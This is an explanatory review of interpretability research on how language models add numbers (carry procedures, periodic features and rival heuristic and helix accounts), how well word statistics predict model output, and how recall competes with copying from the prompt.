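Researchers have verified that much smaller transformers trained only to add use a procedure with explicit carries. In *Arithmetic in Transformers Explained*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2025) trained a two-layer model with three attention heads per layer on five-digit sums, with one token per digit. The model was more than 99.999% accurate.

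Addition is difficult for such a model because it writes the answer from left to right. In 44444 + 55556 = 100000, the first digit depends on a carry that starts in the units and passes through every column, so the model has to work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

It does this by sorting each column into one of three types. A column that adds up to 10 or more produces a carry, one that adds up to 8 or less does not, and one that adds up to 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. For 347 + 655, the units add up to 12, so they produce a carry. The tens and the hundreds both add up to 9, so each passes the carry on, and the answer starts with 1. The model then finds each remaining digit by adding the two digits in its column, adding 1 if a carry arrives, and keeping the last digit of the result, which gives 1002.

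Quirke and colleagues checked this account by mean-ablating each attention head and MLP at each position and recording which answer digits went wrong, and on which kinds of problem. Only 36 of these units mattered. The same steps appeared in all fifteen two-layer models they trained on sums of 5 to 15 digits, with different random starting weights and training methods. These steps are an algorithm in the strict sense, with the column types and carries as intermediate values.

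The importance of a step depends on the test set. An earlier one-layer model could add digits and handle simple carries, but it failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 77778 + 22222. It still answered about 99% of questions correctly. Tracking long chains of carries therefore adds about one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary problems, but accounts for nearly all of the accuracy on problems that contain such a chain. Quirke and colleagues added rare cases of this kind to the two-layer model's training data to make it reliable.

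These models differ from Llama 3 8B and GPT-2-XL in ways that favour a carry procedure, because they process numbers one digit at a time and are trained only on addition. Their success shows that a transformer can learn to carry, but it is weak evidence that a general language model does.

### Periodic features without usable remainders

The wave-based accounts start from the observation that a model's number vectors vary strongly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that this observation implies much less than researchers had assumed. All four people who wrote the 2024 study of GPT-2-XL also co-wrote this paper, which lists that study among the work that drew conclusions from such patterns.

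They found the same periods in every system they examined that was trained on ordinary text. These included transformers such as Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, language models with other designs such as Mamba, and GloVe, an older method that learns word vectors from which words occur together. Even a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text has these periods, though a count can't add. The count presumably has them because people write round numbers more often than others.

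To find out which systems had learned something more useful, Fu and colleagues trained four networks or baselines on identical text and tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder from its vector. They scored the probe by rescaling its accuracy:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

Here T is the divisor, so guessing scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. For remainders after division by 10, a transformer with about 300 million parameters scored 85% and a newer recurrent design called Gated DeltaNet scored 78%. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads text through a running memory, scored at chance, as did the raw number counts. Yet the LSTM's vectors varied more strongly with period 10 than the transformer's.

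A simple case from their proof explains how this is possible. Suppose a model represents each number from 0 to 999 by a single value:

e(n) = A × (last digit of n) + B × (n without its last digit)

With A = 1 and B = 0.001, all numbers ending in 7 lie between 7 and 7.1, and a linear probe can separate the ten groups easily. With B = 20, 37 lies at 67, 38 at 68 and 47 at 87, so the last digits cycle repeatedly along the line. A linear probe can divide the line into at most ten stretches, one for each digit, so its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%. But the variation with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, because its strength depends only on A.

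In general, that strength measures how far apart the average vectors of the ten groups lie. Whether a probe can tell the groups apart also depends on how widely, and in which directions, the vectors within each group are spread. A periodic pattern is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to succeed. The theorem applies only to linear probes. In the example with B = 20, every number still has its own position, so a non-linear computation could in principle recover the last digit.

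What a model learns about remainders depends on how numbers occur in its training text and on the design of the network. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the periodic pattern remained but the probe's score fell to chance. When they kept realistic sequences of numbers but moved them into unrelated text, the score for division by 10 dropped from 85% to 29%. Adding residual connections, which let each layer add to the running total as in a transformer, raised the LSTM's score from chance to 39%.

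When networks are trained on arithmetic alone, what they learn depends on how numbers are split into tokens. With sums of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, the networks learned the remainders almost perfectly. Each output token is then a sum that wraps round at 1,000, so the task includes modular addition. With sums that fit into one token, the networks learned no usable remainders, and what they learned instead varied from run to run. This is consistent with the GPT-2-XL that learned single-token addition from random weights, which had no periodic features.

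Probes can recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the number vectors of GPT-2-XL and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, they can also recover the remainder after division by 3, with a score of 99.8%, although none of the helix's periods supplies it. This information is therefore available to later layers in a simple form, but only interventions such as the frequency filters can show whether those layers use it.

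In one test of usefulness, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned two transformers on additions of six and nine digits: the one trained on normal text and the one trained on text with randomly replaced numbers, both of which have the periodic pattern. The one trained on normal text learned much faster. But random replacement had also removed everything else a model can learn about numbers from text, such as which ones are close in size, so the difference can't be attributed to remainders alone.

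## Rival mechanisms or two descriptions of the same neurons

A neuron that fires whenever a sum is even fits two descriptions. Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a simple remainder rule, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe it with a cosine of period 2. Their accounts of how a model adds could therefore be competing claims or, at least in part, the same finding in different words.

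Both teams found that a small share of the neurons is enough for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues needed about 1.5% of the neurons in the middle and late layers of Llama3-8B, with similar results in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed about 1% of GPT-J's neurons, and nearly three quarters of that 1% lie in eleven MLPs between layers 14 and 27. Nikankin and colleagues searched for rule neurons in GPT-J from layer 17 onwards, so the two sets probably overlap, but neither paper reports by how much. The overlap may be smaller in Llama3-8B, because Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the published rule neurons there have activity patterns unlike those they saw in GPT-J.

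### A rule on a grid can be a wave

Suppose a neuron's response depends only on the second operand, *b*, and equals cos(2π(b − 8)/10). On a grid with one operand on each axis, the response forms parallel stripes that peak where *b* is 8, 18, 28 and so on. Among additions of numbers from 0 to 300, the neuron responds most strongly to exactly the 9,030 that fit the rule "the second operand ends in 8". The matching procedure of Nikankin and colleagues would therefore give the neuron a perfect score of 1 for this rule, above the threshold of 0.6, although its response is a pure wave.

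The procedure uses only the ranking of the problems, so it gives the same result for this neuron as for one that fires only for numbers ending in 8. But the wave is still at 81% of its peak for numbers ending in 7 or 9.

The translation also works in the other direction. If a neuron fires equally for all numbers ending in 8, and for no others, its response is exactly a constant plus five waves, with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix includes three of these periods, 10, 5 and 2, which together account for 56% of the variation in the neuron's response.

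The teams also measured different things. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to a neuron's input, while Nikankin and colleagues mapped its response, which can stay near zero until the input passes a threshold. A smooth wave in the input can therefore produce a response that follows a sharp rule. For example, if the input follows the wave above and the threshold is 0.9, the neuron responds only to numbers ending in 8.

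Some rules have no such counterpart in the helix, as this comparison for addition shows.

| Rule | Closest wave | Is the period in the helix? |
|---|---|---|
| First operand is even | Period 2 in the first operand | Yes |
| Result ends in 8 | Period 10 in the sum | Yes |
| Result has 6 as its tens digit | Period 100 in the sum | Yes |
| Result lies between 150 and 180 | A wave too long to repeat within the range of results | No, though the helix's straight line could help |
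| Result leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 | Period 7 in the sum | No |
| Both operands are equal | Waves in the difference between the operands | No |

A wave with period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265, so it cannot by itself produce a neuron that fires only from 150 to 180. But Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many GPT-J neurons raise and lower the logits of candidate answers with a period of about 200. They suggest that this separates answers below 100 from larger ones. No sum in their experiments exceeded 198, so such a wave peaks only once and acts as a range rule. However, the range of numbers they analysed is also roughly 200 long, so any slow rise or fall across it would show up as a wave of about that period.

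The remainder rules are harder to fit into a purely decimal account. Nikankin and colleagues searched for neurons that matched remainders after division by 2 through 9, 11, 13 and 15. They left out 12, 14 and everything from 16 up because no neurons matched, which implies that at least a few matched 7, 11 and 13. They don't report how many, or for which operations. The two accounts largely describe the same mechanism if most of the important addition neurons belong in the first three rows of the table, but the helix account leaves out a good part of it if many belong in the last three.

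Any pattern on a grid can be written as a sum of waves if the number of waves is unlimited, just as any pattern can be written as a collection of rules if the list is long enough. A description in waves is therefore informative about the network only if a few waves suffice. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) tests this in small networks trained on modular arithmetic in artificial languages. The researchers recorded the MLP's activity for every pair of operands, split the resulting grid into repeating patterns, and ran the network with only a small set of them. The network still solved the task with that set and failed without it. The fit for GPT-J is less compact, with 27 adjustable numbers for each of 4,587 neurons, or about 124,000 in total.

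### A shared sum or separate votes

The two accounts differ more substantially in what happens between the operands and the answer. In the rotation account, a group of layers builds one representation of the sum, which later layers read. In the simplest version of the rule account, each neuron activates when its own condition is met and raises the logits of suitable answers, and the sum isn't represented anywhere until all these contributions are added together.

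A short calculation shows why the period of a neuron's pattern matters here. Before any layer has combined the operands, the residual stream at the last position holds separate information about *a* and *b*. Leaving layer normalisation aside, a neuron's input is a weighted sum of the stream, so it must have the form f(a) + g(b). This is enough to detect large results, because a + b itself has that form. It is not enough to detect even results. An input that tracks evenness has to be high for 0 + 0 and 1 + 1 and low for 0 + 1 and 1 + 0. But the first two inputs add up to

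f(0) + g(0) + f(1) + g(1)

and so do the last two. They can't be high in one case and low in the other.

A neuron whose input follows the last digit of the sum must therefore use a result that earlier layers have already computed. Llama's neurons could combine the operands themselves, because they multiply two values taken from the residual stream, but GPT-J's cannot. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the inputs of important GPT-J neurons depend mostly on the separate operands in layers 14 to 18, and mostly on the sum from layer 19 on. About 700 neurons supply 80% of the direct effect on the logits, and 84% of these neurons come after layer 18. Most of the direct effect on GPT-J's answer therefore seems to come from neurons whose inputs already combine the operands.

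That information could still consist of votes. If rules in layers 14 to 18 have already raised the logits of all even numbers, a later neuron can read that partial tally from the stream. A representation of the sum that later neurons share should be more compact than a tally, and changing it should change everything that depends on it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports results that fit this description for Llama-3.1-8B: swapping 16 directions in the stream after layer 18 changed the answer to the predicted sum almost every time. A tally of votes for some two hundred answers could fit into 16 directions only if the votes followed a few regular patterns, and it would then be hard to say how the tally differed from a representation of the sum.

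### Three positions

Nikankin and colleagues hold that heuristics are primary. They accept the waves but call them "only a partial view", because the heuristics take them as input along with many other features. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* adopts the same framework and lists the number helix among the "alternative explanations".

Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that an algorithm is the main mechanism, at least in GPT-J. They place the helix of the sum "at the heart of the computation" and take their results as evidence that training on ordinary text can produce complex mathematical algorithms. They have reservations about Llama3.1-8B and the missing multiplication step. They don't discuss whether the neurons they study might also be described as rules.

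A third group combines the accounts in two different ways. One claim is that a model contains both mechanisms, in separate parts whose effects add up. If so, it should be possible to remove the rules and leave the rotation working. The other claim is that there is a single set of parts, which researchers can describe neuron by neuron as rules or all together as a rotation algorithm. In that case, removing either removes both.

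The philosophical paper *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* makes both claims. It argues that language models generally run different kinds of mechanisms in parallel, but for addition it cites the two studies together as evidence that models operate across multiple frequencies "or, equivalently, across multiple moduli". This equivalence is mathematically correct for remainders. Anything that depends only on a number's last digit is a sum of waves whose periods divide evenly into 10, and every such sum depends only on the last digit. The equivalence does not extend to ranges, and it doesn't settle whether later layers read a shared sum.

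The paper also uses addition to support its claim that a model has "principled understanding" of a subject when it replaces memorised facts with a compact circuit that produces the right answers for a whole class of problems. Its main example is the small network that learned the Clock, and it treats the addition studies as signs of similar circuits in full-sized models. But Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models they studied had no such general procedure. Thousands of rules are not compact even when described as moduli, so their study only weakly supports this part of the argument.

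The 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B are the best evidence that rules and rotation can describe the same mechanism at different levels. *Arithmetic in the Wild* reports that each neuron writes to the circle whose period matches its own pattern of activity. One of them responds when both operands are even, so it clearly follows a rule. In GPT-J, too, neurons whose input has a given period often raise the scores of answers with the same period. Individually these neurons look like heuristics, but together they produce a set of angles for the sum.

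Yan divides earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic camps and proposes a sequence of stages to connect them. The division is hard to maintain even within Yan's paper, which cites the study of waves in GPT-2-XL first as support for a bag of heuristics and later under abstract representations of number.

### Moving every circle by one

The accounts predict different results if researchers change the model's representation of the sum. For 36 + 59, they could rotate the circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100 by 180, 72, 36 and 3.6 degrees, so that they all represent 96. If later layers read the sum from these circles, the answer should change from 95 to 96, and the same rotations should raise the answer to every other problem by one. Rules that use the operands would still favour 95, so answers would change on some problems but not others, depending on which rules applied.

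The closest experiment so far is the steering in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which worked on only some prompts, and only with the circles enlarged ten times.

That factor allows a rough estimate of the circles' share of the correct answer's lead over the new target. Let *c* be the circles' contribution to that lead and *r* the contribution of everything else. After the circles turn, they put the target ahead by *c*, while everything else still puts the old answer ahead by *r*. The answer therefore changes only if c > r at normal size, or 10c > r at ten times the size. If steering works on a prompt at the larger size but not at the normal one, *c* is between r/10 and *r*, so the circles supply between 9% and 50% of the original lead.

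This calculation assumes that the effect grows in proportion to the size of the circles, which is doubtful because layer normalisation and the neurons are non-linear. If the probes found the circles' directions only approximately, the true share would be higher. Still, the estimate suggests that circles can help cause the answer without accounting for most of it.

None of these studies reports turning every circle by exactly one unit at normal size and counting how many answers change to match. Even if every answer did, this would show only that later layers read a shared sum, which a collection of rules could have produced.

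### New operands, mistakes and missing rules

An algorithm and a set of rules can both handle pairs of numbers that never appeared in training, so generalisation to new pairs doesn't distinguish them. A rule for even operands, for example, works just as well on a new even number. The two accounts differ only over results that were missing from the training data. If a network learned to add without ever seeing a result between 150 and 180, it would have had no chance to learn a rule for that range, but circular representations of numbers learned from other sums might still work there.

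Researchers can't run this test on Llama or GPT-J as they stand, because nobody withheld a range of results from the models' training data. Kantamneni and Tegmark held out numbers only when fitting their own formula. They fitted a helix with period 100 to numbers that did not end in 3, then placed 3, 13, 23 and so on in it. The held-out numbers landed about where they should, with 93 between 89 and 95. The representation of operands is therefore regular, but this doesn't show how the model would add unfamiliar numbers. Yan cites models that were good at ordinary addition but did badly when unfamiliar symbols replaced the digits. That result doesn't favour either account, since rules and circles both depend on what a model has learned about familiar numbers.

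GPT-J's mistakes also fit both explanations so far. Most of its wrong numerical answers are off by 10. Decimal circles would explain this, but so would precise rules for the last digit combined with vague rules for size. A better test would compare problems with the same sum, such as 36 + 59 and 3 + 92. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J builds the sum correctly and makes its mistakes when turning it into an answer. If so, it should make the same kinds of mistakes on both problems, about equally often. If it used rules about operands, its mistakes would differ, because the first problem has two medium-sized operands and the second has a small one and a large one. Neither team reports this comparison. Kantamneni and Tegmark found more mistakes on problems with large operands, but those problems also have large sums.

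The rule account has done best when tested by removing one type of rule. Accuracy usually fell further on the problems that the missing rule covered than on others. If the neurons jointly produce a wave, though, removing those for results ending in 8 should also reduce accuracy considerably on results ending in 7 and 9, and less on those ending in 3. Independent rules would show no such gradient. Nikankin and colleagues did not test for it, because they compared only the problems that fit a rule with those that did not.

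The removal results from Llama-3.1-8B favour a shared sum. Silencing the 28 neurons in layer 18 reduced the model's correct additions by about three quarters. The bag of heuristics in the closely related Llama3-8B has 3,200 neurons spread over 16 layers, and if these contributed independently and with similar weight, losing 28 should hardly matter. Such a large loss makes more sense if later neurons depend on what the 28 write. The 28 could also just contribute unusually strongly, since the researchers selected them for writing to the directions that hold the sum. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by silencing the 28 and checking whether later neurons, such as the one for results from 150 to 180, still respond to the right problems, but none of these studies does so.

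The rule account also lacks a test that the wave account has partly passed. Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs of GPT-J's important neurons with fitted waves, and the model kept about 75% of its performance. The corresponding test for the rule account would make each rule neuron respond at a fixed strength when its rule applies and not at all otherwise. Nikankin and colleagues kept or removed neurons but did not run this test, so it is unclear how many problems a model could solve with the rules exactly as described.

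### Is every network a bag of heuristics?

Some interpretability researchers have discussed a much broader version of the rule account, in which neural networks are only bags of heuristics. Each layer would contain many simple functions learned from the training data, and later layers would build on their outputs. Planning, search and reasoning would be combinations of these functions.

Critics object that no finding could refute the hypothesis, because any computation can be broken down into simple functions if there is no limit on their number. Its defenders admit that some versions have this problem. They reply that the important claim, which could turn out to be false, is that people will be able to understand the parts and their combinations. But this claim does not follow from the hypothesis. Every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, yet a complete list of the gates would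 not explain how the computer edits a photograph.

One proposed remedy is to limit what counts as a heuristic. For instance, each heuristic might take input from fewer than five others and pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Limits like these would make the hypothesis falsifiable, but its defenders have preferred to collect more evidence before committing to any.

GPT-4's performance on shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, illustrates the problem. The model is unusually good at shifts of 13, by far the most common in text, as we would expect if it had learned rules for particular cases. It also does better on small shifts than their frequency would suggest, which looks more like a step-by-step procedure that is more likely to fail with each added step. The heuristics hypothesis could also account for this if each rule moves a letter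 by one place and the rules can combine only a limited number of times. Researchers could at least look for those rules inside a model.

The claim about arithmetic is much easier to test. Nikankin and colleagues specified five types of rule and used them to predict which problems the model would do worse on without particular neurons. They point out that arithmetic is a harder case for heuristics than a board game, because no single heuristic is likely to work for every possible result.

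The board game they have in mind is Othello. Earlier work that they cite found that Othello-GPT, a small network trained to continue lists of moves, predicts legal moves with many heuristics. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes other experiments on the same kind of network. Probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activity, and when researchers changed the stored state of a square, the network chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. Both findings can hold if heuristics compute which discs have changed colour and later layers use the resulting board. A model could do addition in the same way, with heuristics producing a single sum that later layers use. Othello-GPT also seemed to rely less on the stored board near the end of a game, possibly because simpler rules are enough when few squares remain empty.

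## How far word statistics predict a model's output on ordinary text

Arithmetic is a small part of the text that language models process and produce. On ordinary text, the simplest candidates for a major mechanism are word statistics, which researchers can compute from the training text and compare with a model's output.

The simplest statistic is frequency, or unigram probability, which is a word's share of all the words in the text. It favours "the" over "pond" whatever the context. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words. N-gram probability measures how often a word follows the n − 1 words before it. If "upon a" occurs 1,000 times and "time" comes next 950 times, the trigram (three-word) probability of "time" after "upon a" is 95%. If a sequence never occurs, researchers usually "back off" by dropping its first word and counting the shorter sequence.

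Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors, and semantic similarity measures how close those vectors are. After "the pilot landed the", it scores "plane" higher than "sofa", even if neither phrase occurs in the training text.

### Three statistics and 1,418 models

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, report that these three statistics explain up to 98% of the variance in the probabilities that models give to words. They recorded the probability that each model gave to the actual next word, for over 150,000 words in natural sentences from the web. None of the sentences occurred in the models' training data.

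They tested 1,418 saved copies of models from different points in training. These included Pythia transformers with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, versions of GPT-2, and small models with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV. For each copy, they fitted a linear regression to about 78,000 of the words:

log P(model) ≈ β₀ + β₁ × log P(unigram) + β₂ × log P(5-gram) + β₃ × similarity

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the word's vector and the average vector of the words before it. R², the share of variance explained, is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the model's log-probabilities. R² was nearly the same on words held out from the fit and changed little when the counts came from a different body of text.

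The 98% figure is for a model early in training. R² peaked when word frequency had its strongest influence, at 0.86 to 0.98 depending on the model, and then fell sharply. It levelled off in models with fewer than about half a billion parameters and fell furthest in the largest models, though never below 0.5. By then they were already beating smaller models on standard benchmarks, so Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the largest models' predictions reflected more complex cues.

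The test set also favours simple statistics. The context is a single sentence, so no prediction depends on an earlier paragraph, and the researchers excluded sentences with capital letters after the first word, which removes most names. The regression also uses only the probability of the actual next word, so it doesn't show which word the model ranked first.

### The order in which models learn the statistics

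The regression coefficients went through the same stages in every model. First, the influence of word frequency rose steeply and that of similarity rose somewhat, while the 5-gram coefficient stayed near or slightly below zero. Then influence shifted from frequency to 5-grams, and finally the coefficients settled. The shift was greater in larger models.

The correlations with single n-grams peaked one after another, from unigrams to 5-grams. *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) had found the first two steps of this sequence, and *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* (2023) had traced it up to 5-grams in GPT-2. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (Michaelov and Levy, 2026) notes that Pythia's correlations with bigrams and trigrams peak early, around step 1,000 of 143,000.

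Even late in training, the models gave frequent words more probability than their 5-gram counts would justify, although longer sequences predicted the output better than word frequency did.

### Rules built from the last seven tokens

Plain n-grams require an exact match with the preceding words. In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) tested more flexible rules that can keep each recent token, drop it, or replace it with a wildcard that matches any token. If the text so far is "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows that exact phrase, another drops "tired" and counts what follows "the dog", and a third counts what follows "the * dog", where * is any one token. With up to seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules.

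For each prediction, Nguyen chose the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both ranked the same token first. One transformer, with 160 million parameters, was trained on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by GPT-4, and the other, with 1.4 billion, was trained on Wikipedia. The table shows how often the top tokens matched on unseen text, with ranges for two ways of measuring closeness.

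| Rule compared with the transformer | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the 378 rules for each prediction | 78–79% | 65–68% |
| Best plain n-gram for each prediction | 65–66% | 53% |
| One fixed backoff rule for all predictions | 57% | 44% |

The higher figures come from choosing the rule after seeing the transformer's output. They show that some rule usually agrees with the transformer, but they can't be used to predict its output before seeing it. The fixed backoff rule does make predictions in advance, but it matched the Wikipedia model less than half the time. Nguyen calls the rules descriptions rather than explanations because how a model might select among them is unknown.

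A large enough set of rules could match every top choice trivially, because it could include a rule for each token that gave that token all the probability. Nguyen therefore also measured how much probability would have to move between tokens to turn the rule's prediction into the transformer's. Even the best rule required moving 27% on TinyStories and 39% on Wikipedia, though this was less than the 47% and 60% for the fixed rule.

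### What 98% of the variance can leave out

A good fit between word counts and a model's output does not show that the model uses those counts. After "the capital of France is", n-gram counts favour "Paris", and so would a mechanism that retrieves facts about France. Training rewards a model for matching the statistics of text, so any mechanism that predicts text well will usually match them too.

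The remaining variance may contain the cases that matter most. Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 words, of which 990 are ordinary and ten are answers that require reasoning, such as the number of apples left at the end of a story. If the variance of the model's log-probabilities is 9, the total variation is 9,000.

| | 990 ordinary words | 10 answers that require reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability predicted from statistics | Same as the model's | 1.3% each |
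| Probability given by the model | Same as the statistics' | 90% each |
| Squared difference in log-probability | 0 | 18 each |
| Total unexplained variation | 0 | 180 |

The unexplained variation is 180 out of 9,000, so the statistics explain 98% of the variance. But a model that relied on them alone would almost certainly get all ten answers wrong.

R² would also be 98% if the statistics were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on every word, because R² doesn't distinguish small errors on every word from huge errors on a few. With the same variance, an R² of 50%, the lower limit for the large trained models, would mean the statistics were typically wrong by a factor of about eight.

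Cases where simple statistics give the wrong answer are more informative. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) tested whether models prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair. Word frequency alone gave perfect scores on seven grammatical phenomena and scored zero on eight others. On three of those eight, a small GPT-2 model also began at zero, well below the 50% expected by chance, and then improved. This suggests that the model first followed frequency, or something close to it, and later learned to override it, a change that the seven phenomena with perfect scores could not have revealed.

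### Why the fit may still be informative

Michaelov and colleagues have a good argument that the fit is more than a coincidence. Unlike Nguyen's best rules, their regression uses the same three weights for every word, and after the first steps of training it explained at least half the variance in every model they tested. The three architectures process text in different ways, but their log-probabilities correlated at 0.93 or more from step 80 on. The researchers conclude that the task of predicting the next word may itself cause models to go through these stages.

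Nguyen found that when five transformers trained on the same stories in different orders agreed on a prediction, a simple n-gram rule usually approximated it well, even if the exact context was rare. This gives some further support to the idea that the reproducible part of a prediction comes largely from simple statistics. But models using more complex mechanisms would also agree with one another, and with the n-gram counts, wherever the next word is easy to predict.

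Errors are stronger evidence that models rely on word statistics, because a model that took full account of the context should not follow a misleading statistic. Michaelov and colleagues cite experiments in which larger models still favoured common word sequences and words related to the context, even when these were wrong. They also cite an experiment with BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, in which putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" raised the probability of "pilot".

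These experiments show that such cues can affect predictions, but not that the model calculates the researchers' statistics. Michaelov and colleagues say there is no direct evidence yet that similarity to the context has its own causal effect.

### N-gram mechanisms inside models

Transformers can in principle represent any n-gram model exactly. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) points out that this doesn't show they rely on n-grams. It also reports that transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting methods did.

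Models trained on ordinary text show evidence of such mechanisms. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) describes neurons that specialise in particular n-grams. Larger models had more of them, and each layer mostly covered n-grams that earlier layers had not. Measuring these neurons' effect on the output requires a separate test.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) searched GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters for a small set of weights that would reproduce bigram predictions when the others were set to zero. They left the token vectors and normalisation intact. In Pythia-1B, 0.17% of the weights were enough for the next-token log-probabilities to have a correlation of 0.96 with those of bigrams, compared with 0.63 for the full model. Most of the selected weights were in MLPs, with the largest share in the first layer.

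Removing the few bigram weights from the full model badly damaged its predictions, and it just repeated one frequent token. Removing a random set of weights of the same size and layout had almost no effect.

The weights are clearly essential, but bigram statistics may still be a minor part of the final prediction. The first layer also converts the current token into a form that later layers use to predict the next one. Removing that conversion would disrupt every mechanism that depends on it, including ones that use far more context. Chang and Bergen also found that a search can extract bigram predictions from untrained networks, particularly after adding trained token vectors. Finding a bigram subnetwork is therefore weaker evidence than the damage from removing it.

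The bigram subnetwork was still there long after the full model had moved away from bigram predictions. It matched bigrams best more than 2,000 steps after the full model did, and then became harder to isolate. The correlation between a model's output and a statistic can therefore fall even if the model still has the mechanism behind it, perhaps because other mechanisms have come to outweigh it.

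Developers have recently begun to build n-gram lookups into models. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduces Engram, a module that retrieves learned vectors for the last few tokens to free the rest of the network for other computation. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) describes two Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. A gate in the original Engram design tends to open for names and fixed phrases, and suppresses retrieved information that conflicts with the context. Researchers could close such a gate to measure how much the lookup contributes, although the lookup stores learned vectors rather than n-gram counts.

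### How much weight a model gives to frequency

Word frequency has a particularly simple place inside ordinary transformers. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a single direction in the final residual stream that approximately reproduces the frequencies of all common tokens when multiplied by the output matrix. They split each prediction into a part along this direction and a remainder:

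P(word | context) ∝ P(unigram)^λ × L(context)

Here L is the contribution of the remainder, and λ is the weight on frequency. If "the" is 1,000 times as common as "pond", a λ of 1 multiplies the odds of "the" over "pond" by 1,000. A λ of 0.1 doubles them, and a negative λ favours the rarer word.

In Llama models, λ was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words, and rose again when they switched to another article halfway through. Larger models generally weighted frequency less, and λ was slightly negative in Llama-3.1-70B. λ does not capture all of frequency's influence. The two parts of the final vector are at right angles, but the logits they produce can still be correlated, so L may also favour common words.

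Liu and colleagues then changed λ while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct solved 1,536 school maths problems. Reducing it to 65% of its normal value raised accuracy from 87.7% to about 89.5%, while increasing it lowered accuracy. Random changes of the same size made the model worse. In a wider test, the best setting helped all nine models somewhat, but the gain was statistically significant in only two. Choosing the best of several settings also makes a small gain likely by chance.

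Word frequency can change a model's answer, as in a problem where a birthday host shares cookies with four friends and the model has to include the host when dividing the cookies. After the words "There are 4 friends", the unmodified model continued with a comma, counted only the friends and gave the wrong answer, 18. It had given "invited" a probability of 16%, but the comma and the common word "and" ranked higher. With less weight on frequency, "invited" ranked first, and the model then counted the host and reached the correct answer, 15.

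## Competition between mechanisms outside arithmetic

In the cookie problem, word frequency favoured a comma and the context favoured "invited", so the model's choice showed which influence was stronger. This comparison is rarely possible in arithmetic, because rules and rotation both favour the correct sum. In other tasks, researchers have found or built cases where two mechanisms favour different answers, then altered the model to see whether the weaker mechanism could determine the answer instead.

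### A remembered fact against a false statement

Ortu and colleagues used prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". Recalling the fact leads to "Apple", and copying from the prompt leads to "Google". On 10,000 prompts of this kind, GPT-2 small favoured the false answer 96% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B about 70% of the time.

In GPT-2, attention contributed more to the false answer's lead than the MLPs did, and the first five layers contributed almost nothing. In later layers, several heads attended to "Google", the false answer, and raised its logit. Two heads, in layers 10 and 11, accounted for about 70% of all the contributions that reduced this lead. They also attended to "Google", but lowered its logit rather than raising that of "Apple".

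Ortu and colleagues then multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values but raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%.

The experiment shows what the heads can do when amplified, but at normal strength they change few answers. Removing both lowered GPT-2's share of true answers only from 4.13% to 0.65%. The two heads are therefore a minor mechanism by the number of answers they change, even though they contribute the most to the logits against copying.

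### Do the heads favour facts?

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, replaced the false statement with a true one, as in "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Boosting the heads fivefold brought GPT-2's share of correct answers below 90%, and boosting them tenfold brought it below 70%. The heads seem to suppress copying in general, because boosting them should have made no difference if they suppressed only false statements.

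A flaw in the original prompts made this look more like factual recall. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the subject contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the heads boosted tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but on only 23% of the rest, and it gave neither answer on 45% of the rest. Much of the competition in GPT-2 was probably between copying two different words from the prompt. Pythia-6.9B had fewer such prompts, and boosting its heads raised true answers on the others from about 30% to 40%, so it seems to rely more on factual recall.

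Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found that on nearly half of GPT-2's prompts, the model did not rank the true answer first even without the false statement. After correcting the data, they reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, similar changes to the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the mechanism is spread over more heads in this model, or the logit lens misses the heads that matter.

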